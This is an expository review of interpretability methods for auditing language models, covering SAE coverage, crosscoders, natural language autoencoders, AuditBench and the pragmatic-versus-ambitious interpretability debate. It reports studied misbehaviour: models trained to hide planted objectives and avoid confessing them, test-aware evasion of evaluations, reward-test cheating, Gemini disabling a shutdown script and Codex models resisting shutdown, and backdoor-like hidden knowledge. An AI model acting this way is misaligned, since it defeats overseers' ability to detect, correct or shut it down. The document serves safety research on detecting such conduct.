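An NLA's explanation can be false and still earn a high reward. Suppose an activation comes from a text about Korean court records that names no particular source. The false explanation "The text cites the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty" may lead the reconstructor to a vector much closer to the original than the true explanation "A historical text", which fits many different vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw such errors, including an explanation that mentioned those annals when the text didn't.

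They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the input from the Opus NLA's explanations and check them against the text. They report that the explanations made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. A claim that recurred in the explanations for several nearby tokens was more likely to be true, so the auditors give repeated themes more weight. This helps filter out random errors, but not the verbalizer's systematic mistakes, because those also recur.

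The reconstructor offers only a weak check on whether a claim is true. Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but relevant claim hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences hold on average but are too noisy to judge a single claim. All these measurements also concern claims about the input, which can be checked directly. There is no error rate for claims such as that the model "suspects a trap", because nobody can look up whether they are true.

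Reconstruction doesn't reward causal relevance either. Squared error weights each direction by its variance, whether or not later layers use it. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space accounted for at most about 10% of the variance in activations, although it carried most of the effect on two-step reasoning. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, so in principle its explanation could miss everything in the J-space and still reconstruct the activation well.

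To test relevance, an experimenter can edit the explanation. The reconstructor turns both the original and the edited text into vectors, and their difference $\Delta$ becomes a steering direction:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this on the "grab it" couplet, which Opus 4.6 also finishes with "rabbit". Changing every mention of rabbits in the explanation to mice, and carrots to cheese, made the model finish with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This shows that the direction affects the rhyme, but a vector made from text that repeatedly mentions mice might make the model more likely to write "mouse" in any context.

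Their other example avoids this problem. A system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced a vector that made odd answers much more common, a larger effect than a random vector had. The edit didn't mention any numbers, so the vector must have acted on something closer to what the model expected to be rewarded. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

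### What is missing without a mechanism

These methods are most useful when researchers don't know what to look for. For example, no researcher would have thought to build a dataset of activations labelled "secretly Russian". NLAs may also be able to read information that a model stores nonlinearly, which SAEs and linear probes would miss.

A reader can't tell which part of an activation led the verbalizer to write a sentence. An experimenter therefore has nothing specific to ablate, and a claim based on the sentence can't name a unit, as a relevance claim should. A lens is better here because each word has a direction that an experimenter can remove or swap. Neither method shows how the model computed what it represents. When Opus 4.5 works out $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the J-lens shows 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. This gives the order of the steps but not how the model adds,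 whereas the attribution graph for 36 + 59 showed separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum.

Reading an activation with a lens takes far less computation than explaining it with an NLA. For a model with 27 billion parameters, activations of 5,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, the lens takes about 1.3 billion multiplications per activation. Writing a 500-token explanation with an NLA takes about 13.5 trillion, roughly 10,000 times as many. Explaining one activation for each token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean writing five million tokens, which is about the limit of what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider practical. An auditor can therefore run a lens over a whole conversation, but has to choose a few passages for the NLA. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

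Some information may not be expressible in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when mechanistic methods can detect it, and a verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model might not be able to either. If an NLA never mentions a trigger, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

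## How much has been missed

When an auditor searches a model for a dangerous mechanism and finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how much the search could have found. Coverage is the share of what drives a model's behaviour that a method has actually found. Let $e_u$ be the effect of unit $u$ on a stated behaviour, $U$ the set of all units that affect the behaviour, and $F$ the set of those that researchers have found. A simple version is then

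$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{u \in F} |e_u|}{\sum_{u \in U} |e_u|}$$

Nobody can calculate what fraction of a real model's units has been missed, because the denominator includes the units nobody has found. Researchers can only make partial checks. They can compare a dictionary with a list of things the model can clearly describe, measure how much of the behaviour depends on what the dictionary leaves out, or plant a behaviour and see whether an investigator finds it.

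### Good reconstruction without the feature that matters

Reconstruction error is easy to measure, but it is a poor measure of coverage. Suppose a feature makes a model sabotage code and is active on one token in 10 million, where it accounts for 20% of the activation's variance. Leaving it out of the dictionary lowers the average variance explained by two millionths of a percentage point. A dictionary that included this feature and explained 90% of the variance would still explain 90% without it, even though its coverage of the sabotage might be close to zero.

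### Rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) measured how many of a model's concepts an SAE finds. They trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Each explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active features per token. They counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

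| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. To check whether a concept had a feature, Templeton and colleagues ran its name through the model, took the five most active features on the last token and had Sonnet describe them. A person then judged whether any description singled out that concept. A borough would have counted as missing if its feature ranked below the top five or was described too vaguely, so the true share may be higher.

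They also checked 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts almost always had a feature, but rare ones often didn't. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

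Such a dictionary would need about 2.9 billion features in total if 65% of them were dead. For a residual stream of 5,000 numbers, it would have 29 trillion weights, roughly a thousand times as many as a model with 27 billion parameters. The training text also has to contain each concept enough times for the SAE to learn it, so the amount of text should grow in proportion to the number of features, and the compute with the square of that number. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would then take about 7,000 times as much compute. Open dictionaries are much smaller. Sarkar and Deka's largest one for Gemma-2-2B has about a million features, and if the same rule applies, it lacks features for most concepts that occur less than once in a million tokens.

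Some of the dead features might work but rarely activate. A working feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would have only a 1% chance of being active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues still expected that better training could reduce the number of dead features.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" does not establish whether a concept has to be common in the SAE's training text or in Sonnet's for the SAE to learn a feature for it, because the two texts were so similar. If it has to be common in the SAE's text, researchers could find more features for, say, nerve agents by training the SAE on more text about them, but this would only help with dangers someone had already thought of.

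The reconstruction can still preserve a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but an auditor searching the feature descriptions for New York City would find neither feature.

### Diminishing returns from larger dictionaries

OpenAI researchers fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of SAEs for GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the error depends on the number of features $n$ and the number active at once, $k$:

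$$L(n,k) = A(k)\, n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but $B(k)$ doesn't. With the published values and $k = 32$, the error is 0.30 for 16 million features, about the size of OpenAI's largest dictionary. It would be 0.25 for a billion features, and 0.20 of that is the floor $B(k)$. Larger models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

A larger dictionary might also use its extra features on concepts it already has. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats SAE training as a problem of dividing features among concepts. If every concept is a single direction, the best dictionary with $N$ features contains the $N$ most frequent concepts. But a model may represent some concepts along a curve, such as a circle for the days of the week, and an SAE can always approximate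 a curve better with more directions.

Suppose an SAE approximates each point on a circle using the nearest of several evenly spaced directions. Eight directions leave about 5% of the variance unexplained, and 24 leave about 0.6%. If the model uses the circle on 1% of tokens, each of the 16 extra directions reduces the average error by about as much as a new feature for an equally strong concept that occurs once in 36,000 tokens. Minimising the error would therefore favour the extra directions over features for equally strong concepts that are rarer than that.

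In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, a single concept of this kind took up most of the dictionary, so a simulated SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts. They don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows how common real concepts are or what shapes they take. When they trained SAEs on shapes whose points also varied in strength, the SAEs stopped adding directions early, so the problem may be minor in practice. Templeton and colleagues' larger dictionaries both split existing features and found new ones. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest, but the two larger dictionaries also had earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

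Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted scaling laws to 844 open SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope collection, which covers all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. How much a wider dictionary helped varied by layer, and the shape of a layer's activations predicted this better than the layer's depth did. They also trained SAEs on 150 artificial data sets, where the data's number of local dimensions determined how fast error fell with dictionary size, and its curvature determined how much error remained in the largest dictionary. The evidence for an error floor in the Gemma models is weaker, because most layers have only two dictionary sizes in common, which is enough to estimate how fast error falls but not where it levels off. Only six layers in each model had enough sizes to estimate both.

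An SAE's reconstruction error matters for coverage because the model may be using the information in it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the unexplained variance into absent features, an error that a linear function of the activation can predict, and a nonlinear remainder. According to Zaher and colleagues, this remainder stays roughly constant in Gemma 2's middle layers even with a dictionary ten times as wide. They also cite evidence that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction can raise the model's loss several times as much as a random change of the same size. This suggests SAEs tend to lose information the model needs.

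### Searching only what differs between two models

If researchers trust an earlier version of a model, they can shrink the search by looking only at what has changed. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on the activations of two models, A and B, as they read the same text:

$$\hat h^{A} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{A} + b^{A}, \qquad \hat h^{B} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{B} + b^{B}$$

A feature has the same strength $f_j$ in both models but a separate direction in each, $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$. If the length of $d_j^A$ is close to zero and that of $d_j^B$ is not, the feature seems to exist only in B.

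*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that this sign is often wrong. The paper compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. With an L1 penalty, the crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to be new in the chat model, but most were also present in the original. One reason is shrinkage, where the penalty reduces the features' lengths. Suppose a feature should have length 1 in the chat model and 0.08 in the original, and the penalty takes 0.1 off each. The lengths become 0.9 and 0, so the feature appears to be new even though both models have it. Another reason is that the crosscoder may represent the same concept in the original model with a different combination of features. Replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features per batch of text greatly reduced both problems.

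Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the change in behaviour the crosscoder had captured. They fed the original model's middle-layer activations into the remaining layers of the chat model, which moved its predictions away from its usual ones. Adding the difference captured by the crosscoder's features reduced this gap, measured by KL divergence, by 59% over whole responses. Adding the difference in what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct reduced it slightly more. Near the start of a response, the features reduced the gap by 78%, and the unreconstructed part reduced it by less than half as much. Someone who inspected only the features would therefore learn a lot about how the chat model begins an answer, but could miss much of what determines the rest.

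Subtle changes are harder still. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to recover the features behind small changes from fine-tuning.

In March 2026, Anthropic publicised a version that can compare models with different architectures. A standard crosscoder tends to favour shared features, because they reduce the error for both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved a section of the dictionary for each model and shared the rest between them. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the result to a bilingual dictionary with separate sections for words that have no translation.

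Their main comparison was between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with 131,072 features, 5% of them reserved for each model.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the reserved section | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Live features with a good description | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude Opus 4.1 as worth investigating | 251 | 351 |
| Presented as having a clear meaning and steering effect | 4 | 1 |

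This reduces the search from 131,072 features to 602, but the first row is a design choice, so two identical models would also have 6,553 "exclusive" features each. Most of the flagged features concerned general subjects such as violence, hacking or sexual content, often with close equivalents on both lists, and both models refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept that many are probably false positives. In tests on artificial data with known answers, their version generally found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but also produced more false positives. They consider this a good trade-off for safety work, since researchers can identify false positives through further testing but have no way to test features the method missed.

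The features that passed had clear effects. Suppressing one in Qwen led the model to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying the same feature led it to produce Chinese government propaganda. Jiralerspong and Bricken expected a difference of this kind because of earlier research, but they did not expect the feature that controls copyright refusals in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which they found by comparing that model with one from DeepSeek. The copyright feature is therefore better evidence that the method can reveal behaviour nobody was looking for.

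Repeated training runs show how much one comparison can miss. The Chinese government feature appeared in all five runs, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in four. With the section size fixed at 5%, features for Hong Kong and Taiwan each appeared in two of three runs, and a feature for the origins of COVID-19 appeared in one.

A comparison also can't reveal a dangerous feature that both models share, unless it puts the feature in the wrong section. Anthropic suggests using the tool to check each update of a model, and thinks it might have caught the excessive flattery that appeared in GPT-4o in April 2025. But Jiralerspong and Bricken's preliminary experiments suggest that their method works poorly for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, a comparison that checking an update often requires. Anthropic had not yet applied the tool to frontier models.

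### The auditing game of 2025

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what a search should find. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test on the model with the chocolate recipes. Researchers had trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 invented biases in reward models, but it also exploited the other five. This is good evidence that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

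Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. After a period of open-ended work, they received one example of its odd behaviour and had to explain the cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the fourth team, which had no access, failed.

The teams catalogued the model's quirks in conversation and asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also started its answers with text that looked like private notes, which sometimes made it reveal that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. The decisive step was finding the small part of the training data that described the biases. They could then read the list of biases or ask the model for it.

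The best team used an SAE to find that data, which took one researcher 90 minutes. They gave the model text such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until they found one for reward-model biases. But Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text with a similar meaning worked just as well, without looking inside the model, because the query and the documents were both about AI systems behaving badly.

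Anthropic gives another case in which the SAE helped. An auditor who searches the data for a recipe with unwanted chocolate in it finds other recipes. But some of the SAE features active while the model writes such a recipe are for reward-model biases, and turning these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. An SAE can therefore connect a strange behaviour to its source when the two have no words in common.

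The game can't show how much SAEs improve an audit in general. There were four teams and only one worked without the data, so differences in skill could explain part of the result. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

### AuditBench and its results by tool

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the test many times. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or always flattering the user. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. They then trained every model not to confess its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger form of this training.

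The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
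| Fixing the first words of the answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Each of the three techniques above, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best three tools use a second AI model to write varied prompts, run them all and give the agent the results. None of them looks inside the model being studied. The agent used the same techniques poorly when it had to write the prompts itself. In two-thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, the agent never used it.

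Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that read or alter activations (SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering). On average, these tools helped only with the easiest models.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change from internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | almost none |
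| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

SAEs gave little benefit for any of these types of model, although they helped with some behaviours. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAEs, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with the text-completion tool that generates prompts.

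None of the internal tools helped with another behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. This is probably because the SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools read activations from 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts mentioned an Anthropic researcher, even a complete dictionary would have shown nothing unusual. Coverage therefore depends on the prompts as well as the dictionary. Having the model write the user's messages worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version of this model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

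The agent also sometimes missed a behaviour when the SAE had found the right feature. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A better agent might have followed up on that feature. The low scores for SAEs depend partly on Haiku 4.5's skill as an investigator and on how Sheshadri and colleagues filtered the SAE output, so they are a poor estimate of how much the dictionary missed.

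### Objectives that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on the first few tokens of random text. Adding that change back as a steering vector makes the model write text that resembles the training data. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* similarly finds that a single dominant direction of the change in weights is enough to isolate a planted behaviour. An objective that developed gradually over months of varied training might leave no such concentrated trace, and might have no equivalent of the documents that revealed the answer in the auditing game.

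AuditBench's results depended heavily on the method of planting. Averaged over the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training. An objective that a model picks up from rewards for its actions seems closer to the second case, since nobody would have written documents describing it. But Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which kind of training best represents future models.

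Every model in AuditBench also had a fault to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to report a fault in a harmless model. Such false positives are a real risk, because models steered towards honesty often described faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

### Alien concepts and reasoning without words

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, is concerned that current techniques may not work on future models. Its *Interpretability* research agenda lists the cost of training SAEs as a problem to solve, along with two others that more compute alone wouldn't fix.

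A superhuman system may use concepts that people can't understand. An SAE could find the direction for such a concept, but researchers might still be unable to describe it, and current procedures might then discard it. In their comparison of Qwen and Llama, Jiralerspong and Bricken set aside 1,845 live features because their descriptions didn't predict well enough where they were active. Most may be noise, but the filter can't distinguish noise from a real but strange concept. AISI suggests practising on systems that already know things people don't, such as chess programs that play better than any human and models trained on biological data.

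The other problem is that future models may do much of their reasoning in activations, without writing out the steps. If a model took many internal steps between one word and the next, researchers would have no activating text to help them describe the features behind those steps. AISI is unsure whether the current approach would still work.

AISI also raises the open question of whether there are universal mechanisms for lying, which any advanced system would have to use to deceive people. If there are, an auditor could monitor them without first finding every objective that might lead a model to lie.

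## Whether to map the whole model or only what a problem needs

Some researchers want a near-complete account of how a model works, because they think nothing less can rule out a hidden cause of bad behaviour. Others would learn only enough about the model to solve a particular problem. Barez and colleagues list these as separate orientations, ambitious and pragmatic interpretability. Google DeepMind's team announced a move to the pragmatic approach in December 2025, and Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later.

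### The argument for a near-complete account

The argument for mapping the whole model is that a model might behave well only when it detects a test. If so, its outputs can't show whether it is safe, and researchers have to examine its internals. A harmful mechanism could be in any part they haven't examined, so ruling one out means accounting for nearly everything that drives the model's behaviour. The argument also assumes that researchers can do this soon enough for it to be useful.

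We can use Bayes' theorem to see how much depends on coverage. Let $p$ be the probability, before any search, that a model has a harmful mechanism. Let $c$ be the chance that the search finds the mechanism if there is one, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm if there isn't. Then

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-f)}, \qquad P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}$$

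With $p = 10\%$ and $f = 1\%$, the results are:

| Chance of finding the mechanism | Risk after finding nothing | Risk after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 92% |

Better coverage barely changes how much evidence an alarm provides, but it cuts the risk that remains after a search finds nothing almost 50-fold. Clearing a model therefore requires near-complete coverage, though much less is enough to follow up a suspicion. Nobody knows $c$ for a real model, and it would be lower for an unusually well-hidden mechanism.

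The assumption that a near-complete account is reachable has the least support. Its proponents hope for better units, automated research, or both. If neurons are already readable, researchers can study the network without first training a dictionary. Cammarata wants them to test their explanations with experiments "at agentic scale". But they would still have to find out which combinations of neurons matter.

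### The argument for starting from a problem

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why DeepMind's team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Part of the case is that a unit matters to a particular behaviour on particular prompts, so a researcher who hasn't chosen a problem has no basis for ranking units. A complete account would avoid the choice by covering every behaviour, but they think it is still far out of reach. They picture a network as having some readable structure that explains the main drivers of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect its performance. The field has succeeded with the readable structure but made little progress on the rest. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

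They also argue that partial understanding can be enough. Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When the auditors subtracted a single steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to know how the model recognises a test. The vector may also have contained something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues doubt this, but they consider it important to check.

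They also think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, could arrive fairly soon, and they want results that help before it does. To avoid fooling themselves about progress, they recommend choosing a "North Star", which is the real goal for future systems, and a proxy task, which is an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards that goal. They then recommend trying the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, before building anything more complicated.

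Researchers can sometimes explain a behaviour by reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt, without examining its activations. DeepMind's team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, though the behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This explanation may not hold for every model, since a group called Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

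In a companion piece, Google DeepMind's team describes how to apply the idea of relevance to whole sentences in a model's written reasoning. Researchers let the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence $s$ and 100 times from just after it, and compare how often it reaches the right answer:

$$\Delta_s = P(\text{right} \mid \text{text up to and including } s) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{text before } s)$$

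If the model is right about half the time, the sampling error in this difference is about 7 percentage points, so a sentence has to change the success rate by about 14 points to stand out from the noise. The method finds only large effects, but it can reduce thousands of tokens to a few sentences worth studying with internal tools. Attribution graphs can't do this because they explain one token at a time.

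The companion piece also describes interpretability as good at qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise, and says the team now aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". For example, if a model inserts a security hole into monitoring code, investigators can gather evidence about whether it was scheming or confused without explaining the rest of the model. This corresponds to the alarm column in the table above, where moderate coverage is enough as long as the evidence is reliable. At 50% coverage, the risk after an alarm would fall from 85% to 36% if the false alarm rate were 10% instead of 1%.

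### DeepMind's disappointing results with SAEs

Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), measuring progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of features. They now regard this as a tactical mistake. The scores improved, but nobody could say how low the error had to be, or what an SAE with a lower error could do that an earlier one couldn't. They learned more from applying SAEs to a task and comparing them with simpler methods.

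One job was to detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation, while an SAE probe uses a small set $S$ of features:

$$\text{ordinary probe: } w^\top h + b, \qquad \text{SAE probe: } \sum_{i \in S} v_i f_i + b$$

Nanda and colleagues expected the SAE probe to do better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of text, but they report that this prediction was largely false. They reasoned that an ordinary probe can learn an accidental pattern in its training examples, such as their length or style, whereas a feature that represents harmful requests should still work on other kinds of text. Absorption is one possible reason the prediction failed, because it can leave a general feature inactive on requests that a probe on the full activation might still identify.

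SAEs had similarly poor results with unlearning, or removing particular knowledge from a model. They also failed to beat a simple steering vector at suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5, even though the team would have expected them to find cleaner directions for abstract concepts. Nguyen and others did find that SAEs made better classifiers of personal information, but the SAE did worse when the text was all in English.

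AxBench points the same way. Besides the steering test, where SAE features did much worse than prompting, it has a test of concept detection, where a method has to tell from the activations whether a text contains a given concept. A simple competitor is the difference in means:

$$w = \bar h_{\text{with concept}} - \bar h_{\text{without concept}}$$

This takes some labelled examples and one subtraction. It was among the best detectors, and the SAE features did worse.

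DeepMind's team responded by giving SAE research a lower priority. It concluded that SAEs weren't useful enough to justify how much effort the field was putting into them, not that they were useless. The results support that conclusion for tasks where someone already knows which concept to look for. They provide much weaker evidence about whether researchers could eventually understand a whole model, since better units might succeed where SAEs failed.

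### Tasks that favour open-ended search

AxBench and the harmful-intent test both give every method the concept in advance, which takes away the SAE's main advantage. A researcher who knows the concept can collect labelled examples, and a probe trained on them can use all its capacity to detect that concept. An SAE has to divide its features among everything in the training text, with no information about which concepts anyone will need.

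Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend building a dataset when researchers know what they want to study, and using SAEs for unsupervised discovery when they don't. Researchers have used SAEs to find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place, and to help uncover a goal planted in a model. A related method, the cross-layer transcoder, showed Claude planning a rhyme. In each case, a feature suggested an explanation that researchers could then test by other means.

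The same division appears with other units and methods, so it is probably not unique to SAEs. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap tested were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Natural language autoencoders also beat other internal tools in the open-ended audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

But discovery also needs simple baselines. The best tools in AuditBench relied on varied prompts and did not use the model's internals. An internal method could still be worth using if it found behaviours that the prompts missed, even if it found fewer overall. Nanda and colleagues argue more generally that a safety method can catch some of what others miss if it fails for different reasons. Its average score may therefore understate its value.

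### What a proxy task can hide

A method can do well on a proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It could score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. They tell researchers to keep looking for ways that success on the proxy could fail to bring progress toward the goal, but they offer no general test for when this has happened. Barez and colleagues list "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

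This can happen with unlearning, which developers often measure by how much a model's accuracy falls on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. A lower score is supposed to mean that the model has forgotten the material. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had been unlearned on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. In some cases the mechanism resembled a backdoor. A model that has learned to withhold a fact can get the same score as one that has forgotten it, and the difference matters a great deal if someone can undo the withholding.

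This is good evidence for looking inside models, but it doesn't show that researchers need to understand all of a model. Shone and Dunlap asked a specific question, whether the knowledge was still there, and partial evidence from neurons helped answer it. Under the pragmatic approach, their investigation would be a success and the original measure a bad proxy.

A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects more broadly that interpretability research requires work that black-box methods don't, yet the pragmatic approach expects it to beat them on the same measure. The post predicts that, over time, the research that survives will be whatever improves the measure, whether or not it improves understanding. It argues that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because their explanations contain invented claims and aren't linked to any particular part of the activation.

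The objection is strongest when the proxy task measures only performance, as AxBench's steering test does. But Nanda and colleagues also accept correct predictions as proxy tasks, such as predicting the effect of a particular intervention. Replacing Texas with California in Claude's two-step reasoning would qualify, although it improved no safety measure. The post's criticism of natural language autoencoders is also too harsh. Although their output includes invented details, they helped Anthropic's auditors find faulty training examples.

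Another critic, commenting on DeepMind's post, thinks requiring a practical payoff steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true and that their team disagrees about how much weight to give it. They want some of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven research, but think it already attracts more people than its value justifies. They admit that this is mostly an impression, because the balance is hard to judge.

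Their compromise is to let researchers explore freely for a limited time, often two weeks, and then ask whether they have found anything they can test. A researcher who is making progress can continue. This seems reasonable for studying an odd behaviour in an existing model, but two weeks is a short time to develop a new kind of unit. They accept that some research, such as work on new architectures, needs longer.

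They also hold research on toy networks and GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because it is easy to end up studying quirks that don't occur in frontier models. Much of the evidence on circuits comes from GPT-2 small, so on this view it is better evidence about the methods than about how current models work. However, researchers can check a method much more thoroughly on a small model, where they can test every head or even know the right answer in advance.

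### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic was the company most closely associated with the ambitious approach. Its interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team's priorities had changed substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on research it expects to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

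One reason is that models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the thinking happens only in the activations, people who read the text will miss more problems. Anthropic therefore wants to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

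DeepMind's argument also depends partly on written reasoning being informative. Its team could explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown because the model's written reasoning showed its confusion. Resampling sentences requires written reasoning too. As that reasoning becomes less informative, these simple baselines will get worse, and internal methods will be worth using on more problems, even by pragmatic standards. In its companion piece, DeepMind expects the same problem if developers switch to models that reason in vectors instead of words.

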